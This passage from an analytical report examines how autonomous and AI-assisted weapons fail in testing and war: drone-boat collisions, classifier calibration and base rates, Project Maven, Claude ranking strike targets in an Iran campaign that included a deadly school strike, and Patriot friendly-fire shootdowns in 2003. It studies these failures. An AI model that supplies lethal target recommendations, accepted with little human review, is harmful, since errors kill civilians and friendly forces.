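Some flights have moved closer to operational testing. While the YFQ-42A was grounded in April, airmen from an experimental unit flew several YFQ-44A sorties without relying on engineers or test pilots. They were working on how to deploy and maintain the aircraft, so a good result would be better evidence about ground crews' procedures than about air combat.

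### The drone boats off California

In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one from Saronic stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a boat from Saronic's rival BlackSea Technologies ran into it, according to The Independent's account of a Reuters investigation. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave and rising out of the water.

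A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when someone mistakenly sent a command that started the vessel's engine. The vessel suddenly accelerated, and the support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

Reuters reporter David Jeans attributes both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. This explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the events, and the Navy and both companies declined to comment. It is plausible but much less detailed than an accident report, and it does not establish whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, or detected it and never received or carried out a command to turn. The first fault would call for better sensors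 or recognition, and the second for a better connection between programs.

Two programs can each pass their own tests and still fail together. Suppose the autonomy software sends a new speed command every second, and the boat's controller keeps the last speed it received if the messages stop. Both designs are reasonable on their own. But if the messages stop for three seconds just when the boat should slow down from 30 knots, it will travel about 46 metres without slowing. If the companies that make the two programs each simulate the other's software as instant and reliable, neither will find the problem.

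The reports don't establish whether anyone had simulated these situations, so the accidents don't prove that simulation failed. A stopped boat in the path of a moving one is an obvious case to simulate. Towing is easier to overlook, because it happens before or after the mission and engineers tend to simulate missions. A hazard analysis could have caught the towing danger more cheaply than simulation or a live trial. Analysts who list "start engine" as a command and ask when it would be dangerous should think of a tow rope fairly soon, and could require the boat to reject the command until someone confirms that the rope is off.

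### What live trials expose, and what they miss

A simulator could in principle reproduce all four of these problems, but only if its builders had included something specific:

| Problem in the live trial | What a simulator would have needed |
|---|---|
| The X-62A closed in too fast for a gunshot | A measure of what pilots consider a safe and stable approach |
| The YFQ-42A's autopilot miscalculated its weight and balance | The aircraft's true weight and balance, from a source separate from the autopilot |
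| A towed boat started its engine | A tow, and an operator who sends the wrong command |
| One drone boat struck another | Both companies' real software, with real message delays |

A live trial includes details that a simulator's builders would have to specify in advance, such as the aircraft's true weight, late messages and unplanned human mistakes. This makes live trials particularly good at exposing faults of integration, timing and handling, even when a programme can afford only a few.

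A few flights are still unlikely to reveal rare faults. If a dangerous combination of conditions occurs on one flight in 1,000, the chance of meeting it at least once in 21 flights is about 2%. Testers can stage the combination deliberately, but only if someone has thought of it.

None of these trials involved a real enemy either. The F-16 pilot in 2023 was a colleague following the same safety rules. An enemy could dive below 10,000 feet or fly within 1,000 feet of the X-62A, either of which would have ended the test. An agent for use in war would need to be trained with different limits, and testers couldn't assume that it would then behave the same way. An enemy would also try to jam the radio links that the boats and uncrewed fighters depend on.

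The missile shots also didn't test whether the system could tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner, because testers had already decided that the digital target was an enemy.

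## Target recognition outside the conditions it was trained on

The example drone uses an image classifier to distinguish missile launchers from other vehicles. For each picture, the classifier returns a label, such as "launcher", and a confidence score. The score can stay high in conditions where most of the labels are wrong, so letting the drone attack only when the score is high is not a reliable safeguard in unfamiliar conditions.

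### How a picture becomes a label

A classifier works in roughly four steps:

1. Software cuts a patch containing an object out of the camera image.
2. The model calculates a number for each label it knows. The number is usually higher when the patch resembles training images with that label.
3. A formula called softmax turns the numbers into percentages that add up to 100. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number, then divides each result by their total.
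4. The label with the highest percentage becomes the output, and its percentage is the confidence score.

Suppose the numbers are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus". Softmax turns them into about 84%, 11% and 4%. Now suppose a second model always produces numbers twice as large, here 8, 4 and 2. Doubling doesn't change the order, so the two models give every image the same label and are right equally often. But the second model's confidence in "launcher" is about 98%, so at most one of the two models can have confidence scores that match its accuracy.

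Engineers call a model calibrated if, for example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. Training often makes models overconfident because it keeps raising their confidence in the correct label even after they label the training images correctly. Engineers can correct this by lowering the confidence scores until they match the model's accuracy on images held back from training. But the corrected scores may not match its accuracy on images from another season or sensor.

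The percentages also have to add up to 100 across the labels the model was trained on. If a tractor drives past, this model has to divide 100% among launcher, truck and bus, and may well give most of it to one of them. Adding an "other" label helps, but the model has to learn that label from examples too.

### Precision and recall

Accuracy is the share of all images that the model labels correctly. Recall and precision are narrower measures, and more informative for a weapon. Recall is the share of real launchers that the model labels as launchers, and precision is the share of objects it labels as launchers that are launchers. A weapon with low recall fails to attack some launchers, while one with low precision attacks other objects.

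Precision depends on how rare the target is. Suppose a model finds 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers, both in a test set and over the area where the drone will hunt:

| | Test set | Search area |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 100 | 9,990 |
| Launchers labelled "launcher" | 90 | 9 |
| Other vehicles labelled "launcher" | 1 | 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
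| Precision | 99% | 8% |

The model recognizes each kind of vehicle as well in one place as in the other, but in the search area 100 of the 109 objects it labels as launchers are something else. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 99% precision for a drone whose target reports in the search area are wrong more than 90% of the time. Raising the confidence score required for an attack usually lowers recall and improves precision, but it improves precision only if the wrong labels tend to have lower scores than the right ones.

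### An Air Force recogniser at a new angle

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recogniser whose confidence scores were badly wrong. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the recogniser first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

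Suppose the average score was 90%. At least half of the labels must then have scored 80% or more, or the average would have been lower. Only a quarter of all the labels were right, so at most half of the high-scoring labels were right, even if every correct label was among them. A commander who required 80% confidence before an attack would still have chosen the wrong target at least half the time.

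These are rough figures from a talk, and the article doesn't give the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change made performance worse. Testers would have to vary them one at a time to find out.

Cummings told Defense One that this kind of brittleness comes from training on too many images from one vantage point. Car developers can collect more pictures, but Russian and Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph than pedestrians, so researchers increasingly generate artificial training images from real ones. These images can have the same gaps as a simulator.

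### The Marines and the cardboard box

Missed targets can be harder to notice than wrong labels. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells an experiment from Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA was developing a robot to warn a squad when people approached in complex urban surroundings. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach and touch the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved forward under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

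The Air Force's recogniser at least produced labels that an analyst could check. When a detector misses someone, it raises no alert, so the squad doesn't see even a low score indicating that something might be there.

The detector failed all eight times, but the Marines were trying to beat it, so the result doesn't measure how often it would fail in use. Enemies would also try to beat it, though, and these Marines needed only a day. Another six days of walking would probably not have revealed the problem. Scharre says the experiment doesn't reflect what AI could do by 2023, and a detector trained on more varied movement might well catch the somersaults. He thinks the lasting difficulty is that people can keep inventing new ways to hide.

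In 2026, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). This is one manufacturer's estimate rather than a test result, though he has little commercial reason to make the technology sound worse than it is.

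### Project Maven, in clear weather and snow

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a history of the project by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. The first users, special operators in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. Later they found that it sometimes helped, as when it detected a person hiding in the bushes during a raid whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

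*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the US military introduced AI into its targeting there, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. This is evidence against the claim that early Maven protected civilians. It doesn't establish that Maven endangered them, because the increase could have had other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes.

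In early 2024, Bloomberg reported that members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. On a snowy day, Maven's figure could drop to 30%. *Maven*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 84% and 60% but applies them to objects in general. Discussing a 2011 friendly-fire incident, one of Maven's team members said that "the machine can't be worse than a human". As a general claim, that doesn't fit these figures.

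It isn't clear from these reports whether 60% is recall or precision. If it is recall, Maven missed four in ten tanks. If it is precision, four in ten of the objects it identified as tanks were something else, which would put people in nearby civilian vehicles at much greater risk. The reports also don't establish whether the soldiers and the software saw the same images, or how long the soldiers had to look at each one.

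A recogniser that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful for searching. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. If the accuracy figures are recall, the share of tanks found, then analysts with time to look at one image in ten would find about 8% of all the tanks. Maven, looking at every image, would find 60%, or 30% in snow. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point similarly holds that algorithms can outperform people in scale but "not necessarily in accuracy". But the advantage depends on someone checking the detections before anyone fires. The example drone's operator has to do that from the drone's own picture, in the few seconds before the weapon is released.

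A test set can easily hide a weakness like Maven's in snow. Suppose the example drone's classifier gets 90% of clear images right and 30% of images with snow:

- If 5% of the test images show snow, it scores 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%.
- If 60% of the images in use show snow, it scores 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 30% = 54%.

If the model also gives every label a confidence of 87%, it will look perfectly calibrated on the test set as a whole, even though its confidence is 57 points too high in snow.

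Testers can avoid this by reporting each condition separately. A buyer who knows both the 90% and the 30% can redo the calculation for Norway in January. But a test set of 200 images with 5% snow contains only ten snow images. If the system gets three of those right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 7% to 65%, so testers need far more snow images than a representative sample would contain. They also have to think of each condition before they can test it, and the 30% may no longer apply if the enemy paints its launchers white.

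### What Kuntz wants the Pentagon to measure

Carol Kuntz's *Artificial Intelligence and War* (2025), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to make such predictions. She distinguishes accuracy from robustness. For her, accuracy is whether an algorithm will identify an enemy tank, and only an enemy tank, in a particular battle on a particular day. Robustness is whether an algorithm that worked in the past will work in a future operation that nobody has fully specified. Her argument has three premises:

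1. Before officials authorise a sensitive use of AI, such as a network that finds targets and fires at them, they have to predict its military effects and whether it will comply with the law of war.
2. Those predictions require knowing how accurate the algorithm will be in the new setting.
3. Some individual programmes have excellent measures of their own, but the Pentagon does not appear to be developing tools that would support such predictions across the department.

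Conclusion: officials cannot yet responsibly authorise these uses.

Premise 3 is hard for outsiders to check because some of the relevant work may be classified, and Kuntz words it cautiously. Supporters of rapid adoption could also object that commanders have always used weapons with uncertain effects, and that delay is dangerous if a rival doesn't wait. Kuntz has some sympathy with this objection. She thinks such networks may be needed to defend Taiwan, and she opposes a new legal ban on autonomous weapons. Partly for these reasons, she considers the missing tools urgent.

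Kuntz proposes several remedies:

- Measure how far new inputs differ from the training data, and how much accuracy the difference costs, as many businesses already do.
- Train recognisers on several kinds of sensor data, such as heat and metal content as well as appearance.
- Tell military users what an algorithm assumes, and run exercises in which one of the assumptions fails.
- Let commanders raise the confidence an algorithm needs before it identifies a target, for example when civilians may be present.
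- Equip some units to collect new data and retrain an algorithm in the field.

Detecting that new images differ from the training set looks especially useful for a drone, because software can do it without knowing what the images show. A drone over its first snowfield could warn its operator immediately. But someone has to identify the objects in the new images correctly to measure how much accuracy the drone has lost.

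Testing every combination of vehicle and conditions takes a lot of labelled data. Ten vehicle types, four seasons, three sensors and three levels of camouflage make 360 combinations. At 300 images each, testers would need 108,000 correctly labelled images. The combinations that matter most in war may be the hardest to photograph beforehand. In one of Kuntz's examples, analysts train a recogniser on Russian exercises in winter, when the trees are bare and the vehicles are in plain view, but the invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are under high-quality camouflage.

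Letting commanders raise the required confidence is risky unless the scores are calibrated for the place where the drone is flying. The Air Force's recogniser could have scored above a high threshold and still been wrong. A higher threshold also can't help in another of Kuntz's examples, where both sides use Russian tanks, because the label "Russian tank" can be correct, with a justified confidence of 99%, when the crew inside are allies. Retraining in the field could help with unexpected snow, but it would produce an untested version in the middle of a battle.

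Kuntz would keep generative AI out of targeting and firing networks until developers deal with its random errors, but would let intelligence analysts use it if they understood the risk. Eight months after her report, the American use of Claude in Iran fell somewhere between these two uses.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

By 2026 Maven had become a large programme that included the Maven Smart System, Palantir's map-based targeting software. CSIS explains that computer-vision models find and label possible targets in drone and satellite imagery. Language models can then look for patterns across thousands of these detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Claude had powered these language functions up to that point. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post account that the system suggested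 hundreds of targets in the Iran campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The administration's count was 11,000 when the war entered its 32nd day, as Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites a Central Command figure of more than 13,000 by 9 April. (In Newsweek, O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the 13,000 at the one-month mark, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's count.)

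None of these accounts gives an error rate for the campaign. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but this matches the 2024 figure and is probably the same one. If so, it describes an older version of the image recognition and doesn't cover Claude's work. An error rate for Claude would be harder to define, because an analyst can check whether an object labelled as a tank is a tank, but has no correct ranking of targets to compare Claude's with. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, likewise argues that the usual grounds for trusting a system, such as validation and calibration, help least when it is generating plans or predictions.

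The strike count doesn't show how accurate the targeting was, because it rises by one whether the missile hits a launcher or a school. A count of 13,000 would include 130 mistaken strikes if 1% of the targets were wrong, and 2,080 if 16% were. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had conflated speed and scale with military victory. Leaders could also mistake speed and scale for accuracy.

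Higher speed can make errors more likely by leaving less time for checks. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a Maven targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people working twelve-hour shifts had to review 5,000 targets a day, they would have less than three minutes for each. An officer quoted in Manson's book used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe rapidly agreeing with the algorithm.

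One of the strikes on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The role of AI is disputed. In March, former officials blamed people who had put outdated information into the target lists (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found several contributing causes, including old satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI (cited in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site (cited in EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

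These accounts may be compatible, since people can leave an old entry in a database, software can turn it into a recommendation, and a hurried reviewer can approve it. The school had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. If the target file still described the old compound, comparing new satellite images with old ones might have helped, where better recognition of tanks would not. Albergotti notes that computer vision can make this comparison.

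One terrible mistake also doesn't show whether Maven made mistaken strikes more or less common. American strikes in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in August 2021, according to Lawfare. Maven had no part in the 2021 strike, according to Kraus.

To estimate an error rate, investigators could pick 300 of the 13,000 strikes at random and establish what was at each site. If all 300 were valid targets, the upper confidence bound on the error rate would be 1% by the formula for failure-free trials, or 130 mistaken strikes across the campaign. This estimate would cover the software and its human reviewers together. To judge the software alone, investigators would also need the recommendations that the reviewers rejected.

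## Patriot missile batteries and friendly aircraft in 2003

Nobody has published such a check of the Iran strikes, but investigators have accounted for every target that American Patriot batteries engaged during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine of the eleven were Iraqi missiles. The other two were a British and an American aircraft, and the three airmen aboard them died.

The US Army has used the Patriot air-defence system since the early 1980s, and by 2003 testers had worked with it for about twenty years. Its software at the time classified radar tracks by criteria that engineers had written, so they could look up what it would treat as a missile, which they couldn't do with a learned classifier. If such a system could still surprise its users in war, a force has little reason to expect fewer surprises from a new system with an opaque model.

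A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control van with a small crew. In semi-automatic mode, the crew has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system that the United States built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, led the Army's study of what went wrong with the crews in 2003.

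### How a battery shot down a Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into what followed:

1. The Tornado began its descent, and its flight path matched the software's description of an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Engineers had made the description very broad to cover the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have based a much narrower one on the known threat from Iraq.
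2. The battery sent the aircraft an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code. No answer came. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's computer.
3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. The poor connection may also explain the missing codes.
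4. The crew's main job was to protect troops from ballistic missiles, but their rules let them fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little work on spotting false alarms.
5. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both men aboard. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

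(The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but this refers to its isolation from headquarters rather than to its software.)

Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the crew had less than ten seconds. That is probably too short to ask a neighbouring battery's crew what they see, though a minute would be enough. The British inquiry's figure of a minute seems more reliable, since the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from both sides. But the two figures may measure different periods, such as the time from the first warning and the time left after the software had classified the aircraft.

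The American investigation emphasised the broken equipment. It found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. The British findings are more useful for predicting the next accident, because a large air force will always have some aircraft with faulty equipment, and a battery with the same criteria, rules and training could shoot down another one.

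### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Friendly aircraft also became a danger to the batteries. An American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar, believing it was part of an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes another F-16 pilot, who said that the Patriots "scared the Hell out of us". A test that counts only wrongful launches would miss this kind of harm, because the battery provoked an attack without firing.

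After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. Batteries kept their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, a ballistic missile track appeared near Karbala in central Iraq, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare. But the software was still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that was flying back to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

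The precaution that commanders adopted after losing the Tornado therefore helped cause the loss of the F/A-18. They had introduced it within eleven days, during a war, and it changed what an ordinary order meant. Analysts using STPA would have asked when it is unsafe to make a launcher ready, and could easily have identified the danger of doing so while the battery is in automatic mode.

Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says there was no missile, so when the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the target's expected position, it found the F/A-18 instead. According to the US military's summary, as reported in a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Better classification criteria might prevent the error the military describes, but avoiding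 the one Hawley describes would require preventing the interference or recognising tracks that don't correspond to a real object.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries told the command centre they had detected a missile. If radars were interfering with one another, the interference could have misled both batteries. The second report would then have added little evidence, though it must have looked like strong confirmation.

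In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) draws on his time as a reporter with the battalion before and early in the invasion, and on unnamed sources for the shootdown. They told him that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the plane of White's fellow pilot as a missile too. Its officers had more time, and despite orders to launch, they examined the flight data and held their fire. This comparison suggests that a few more seconds and one simple check could have saved White, though it would be stronger if the sources were named. Riggs also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which makes it hard to verify any account in detail.

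### What the tests had shown and what they had left out

The main weaknesses all predated 2003. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that Patriot crews in tests with real aircraft would have shot down friendly planes if their missiles had been real. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s, and the military confirmed similar problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

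The Army expected human operators to compensate for unreliable classification. According to Hawley, no one ever tested whether they could. Testers looked mainly at hardware and software and often relied on questionnaires to assess how people used them. But the Army had not included the known classification problems in operators' training, and operators can't report a weakness they don't know about.

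The tests also failed to prepare crews for the combination of conditions in Iraq. There were 60 batteries, some with weak links to their headquarters, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board writes that batteries may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen somewhere. It also found that the systems lacked the means to match up tracks from different radars. Soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen anything like the false missile tracks that appeared in Kuwait. The manufacturer's trainer couldn't get the system to reproduce those tracks, so the crews couldn't practise telling them from real missiles.

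According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks just before the war, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. About two months before White's death, Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait when an employee of the manufacturer burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

Hawley describes how the Army set warnings aside without anyone having to reject them. Officials classed operator mistakes as isolated training issues to be fixed later, and most never were. The procedures encouraged this. When a test exposes a hardware fault, the programme manager must produce a plan for fixing it before the Army releases the equipment to units. The evaluators had no power to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training.

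Hawley had warned in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode. He says a member of the investigating team later told him his paper had "predicted everything that happened". That may be generous, since the original paper was unpublished and Hawley is our only source for the remark. He himself claims only that specialists like him can predict very well what kinds of error an automated system will produce, but very poorly how many there will be or when. Knowing the kind of error would have been enough to load the missing codes or train crews to check a target's speed.

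### Why half the alarms can be false

Like the launcher classifier's labels, a battery's alarms become less reliable when real targets are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile missiles. It recognises every missile and mistakes only 0.1% of the aircraft for missiles:

- True alarms: 10 × 100% = 10.
- False alarms: 10,000 × 0.1% = 10.
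- Share of alarms that are false: 10 ÷ 20 = 50%.

If a crew fires at every alarm, half of its targets will be friendly aircraft. In a heavy attack with 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft, the same software would produce 100 true alarms and, on average, 0.1 false ones, so the crew could trust almost every alarm. The two cases differ in their base rate, the proportion of hostile tracks among all tracks.

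Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but the Defense Science Board counted more than 4,000 friendly sorties in Iraq for every missile that the batteries engaged. The batteries wrongly fired on friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or about once in every 20,000. Those two shots were 18% of the eleven engagements, a figure closer to what a crew needs to know when an alarm sounds, though it leaves out the false alarms that crews recognised in time. The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles, because all nine real missiles were ballistic and the only target that an American battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

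In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Coyle asked why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Any aircraft in the sky was indeed almost certainly friendly, but knowing this could help only a crew that suspected its target was an aircraft, and both crews' screens showed the target as a missile.

The identification signal was also a weaker safeguard than it seemed. If 1% of the 10,000 aircraft have broken identification equipment, and 10% of those fly a path that meets the criteria for a missile, the result is the ten false alarms. A crew member who sees a missile symbol, challenges the target again and gets no answer may take the silence as confirmation that it is a missile. But the software had already used the lack of an answer to classify the track, so the crew would be counting the same evidence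 twice. Checking the target's speed, or calling someone with a different view of it, would give them new evidence.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Hawley considers it a major contributor to both shootdowns, but mainly blames the people who designed the system and trained the crews. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army's investigators criticised the crews' training as "rote drills", and inexperienced soldiers often held key positions in the control vans.

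There is stronger evidence that the Army as an institution trusted the system too much than that individual crews were biased. The Army had years of contrary test results and still taught crews to rely on the system. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado did challenge it and received no answer, and careful people with the same screen, rules and radio might have fired too.

An experiment could separate a crew's bias from the difficulty of its task. Testers could show the same 50 ambiguous friendly tracks to two groups of crews, labeling the tracks as missiles for only one group. If the crews without the label fired at 5 tracks and the crews with it fired at 30, the label would account for the additional 25. In the wargame, an AI weapon's stated accuracy made no significant difference to experts' choices. That result is weaker evidence of automation bias because the players recommended policy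 and never had to accept or reject a particular target.

Such an experiment would also show how much protection the crew adds. In the invented example with ten false alarms, two friendly aircraft remain in danger if the crew catches eight, and all ten do if it accepts every label. Both cases may qualify as human control under official policy. Hawley considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

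### The case for firing quickly

Slower human control might have led to more deaths than it prevented. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Commanders feared that Iraq would use chemical warheads, and according to Riggs, they credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers.

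Suppose that a missile would kill 50 people if it got through and that a wrongful shot would kill a crew of two. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, holding fire leads to 50p deaths on average and firing leads to 2(1 − p). These are equal when p is about 4%, so if there is no time to check, firing saves lives on average even when nine alarms in ten are false. The 50% false-alarm rate is therefore no reason for a crew to ignore its alarms.

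But the calculation leaves out any checks the crew could make in the time available, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably had time for one. An anti-radiation missile also mainly threatens the radar and the people near it, so fewer lives depend on an instant response than when a missile is heading for a crowded camp. Several of the remedies would have taken the crew no time. Engineers could have narrowed the criteria before the war, someone could have loaded the missing codes, and planners could have kept returning aircraft clear of the batteries. Patriot units were already selective in other ways. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that they did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were predicted to land.

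After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to get that approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop, so the rest of the war provides no evidence about whether the restriction was safe.

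### What changed afterwards

The British inquiry's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft complete an identification check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of every type of equipment failure. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up protected return routes for aircraft, giving Patriot operators more control, and training crews on confusing scenarios that included events they had not been briefed on.

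In 2006 the Army tested revised software and a larger command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to run an engagement. Hawley's team found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The soldiers had not trained well enough for the test, so its organisers rewrote some events to suit what the soldiers could do. Hawley says the problems with training and human performance were nonetheless mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

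By 2017, he thought the most important improvement was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. Crews learned to question its classifications, and their training included incidents like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

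The Army had modelled its larger command post on the control rooms of Navy cruisers with the Aegis air-defence system. In December 2024 one of those cruisers, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and shot one down. The jet's crew ejected. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators concluded that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his control-room team couldn't help him understand it.

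## Learning from combat use of drones in Ukraine

The Army knew about Patriot's faults for about a decade before a war prompted it to act on them. The case for fielding AI-guided weapons early is that combat reveals such faults, and engineers in close touch with front-line units can then correct them in weeks. A test range doesn't have an enemy who moves his jammers overnight, and few testers would think to have a neighbouring unit switch on its own jammer without telling anyone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who says that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones.

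The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, which were written for places such as Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare. The drone's radio used fixed frequencies, and in 2022 Russian jammers shortened its range and broke its radio links. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years, and its newer X10D can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

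This is a success for learning in combat, but Skydio told CSIS that it had warned about jamming beforehand, so the war mainly gave people a reason to fix a weakness the company already knew about. The work also took far longer than a few weeks.

### How terminal guidance works

Most Ukrainian strike drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video, known as first-person-view or FPV drones. Portable Russian jammers protect valuable vehicles out to about 200 or 300 metres, so the pilot often loses control just before impact. AI terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch:

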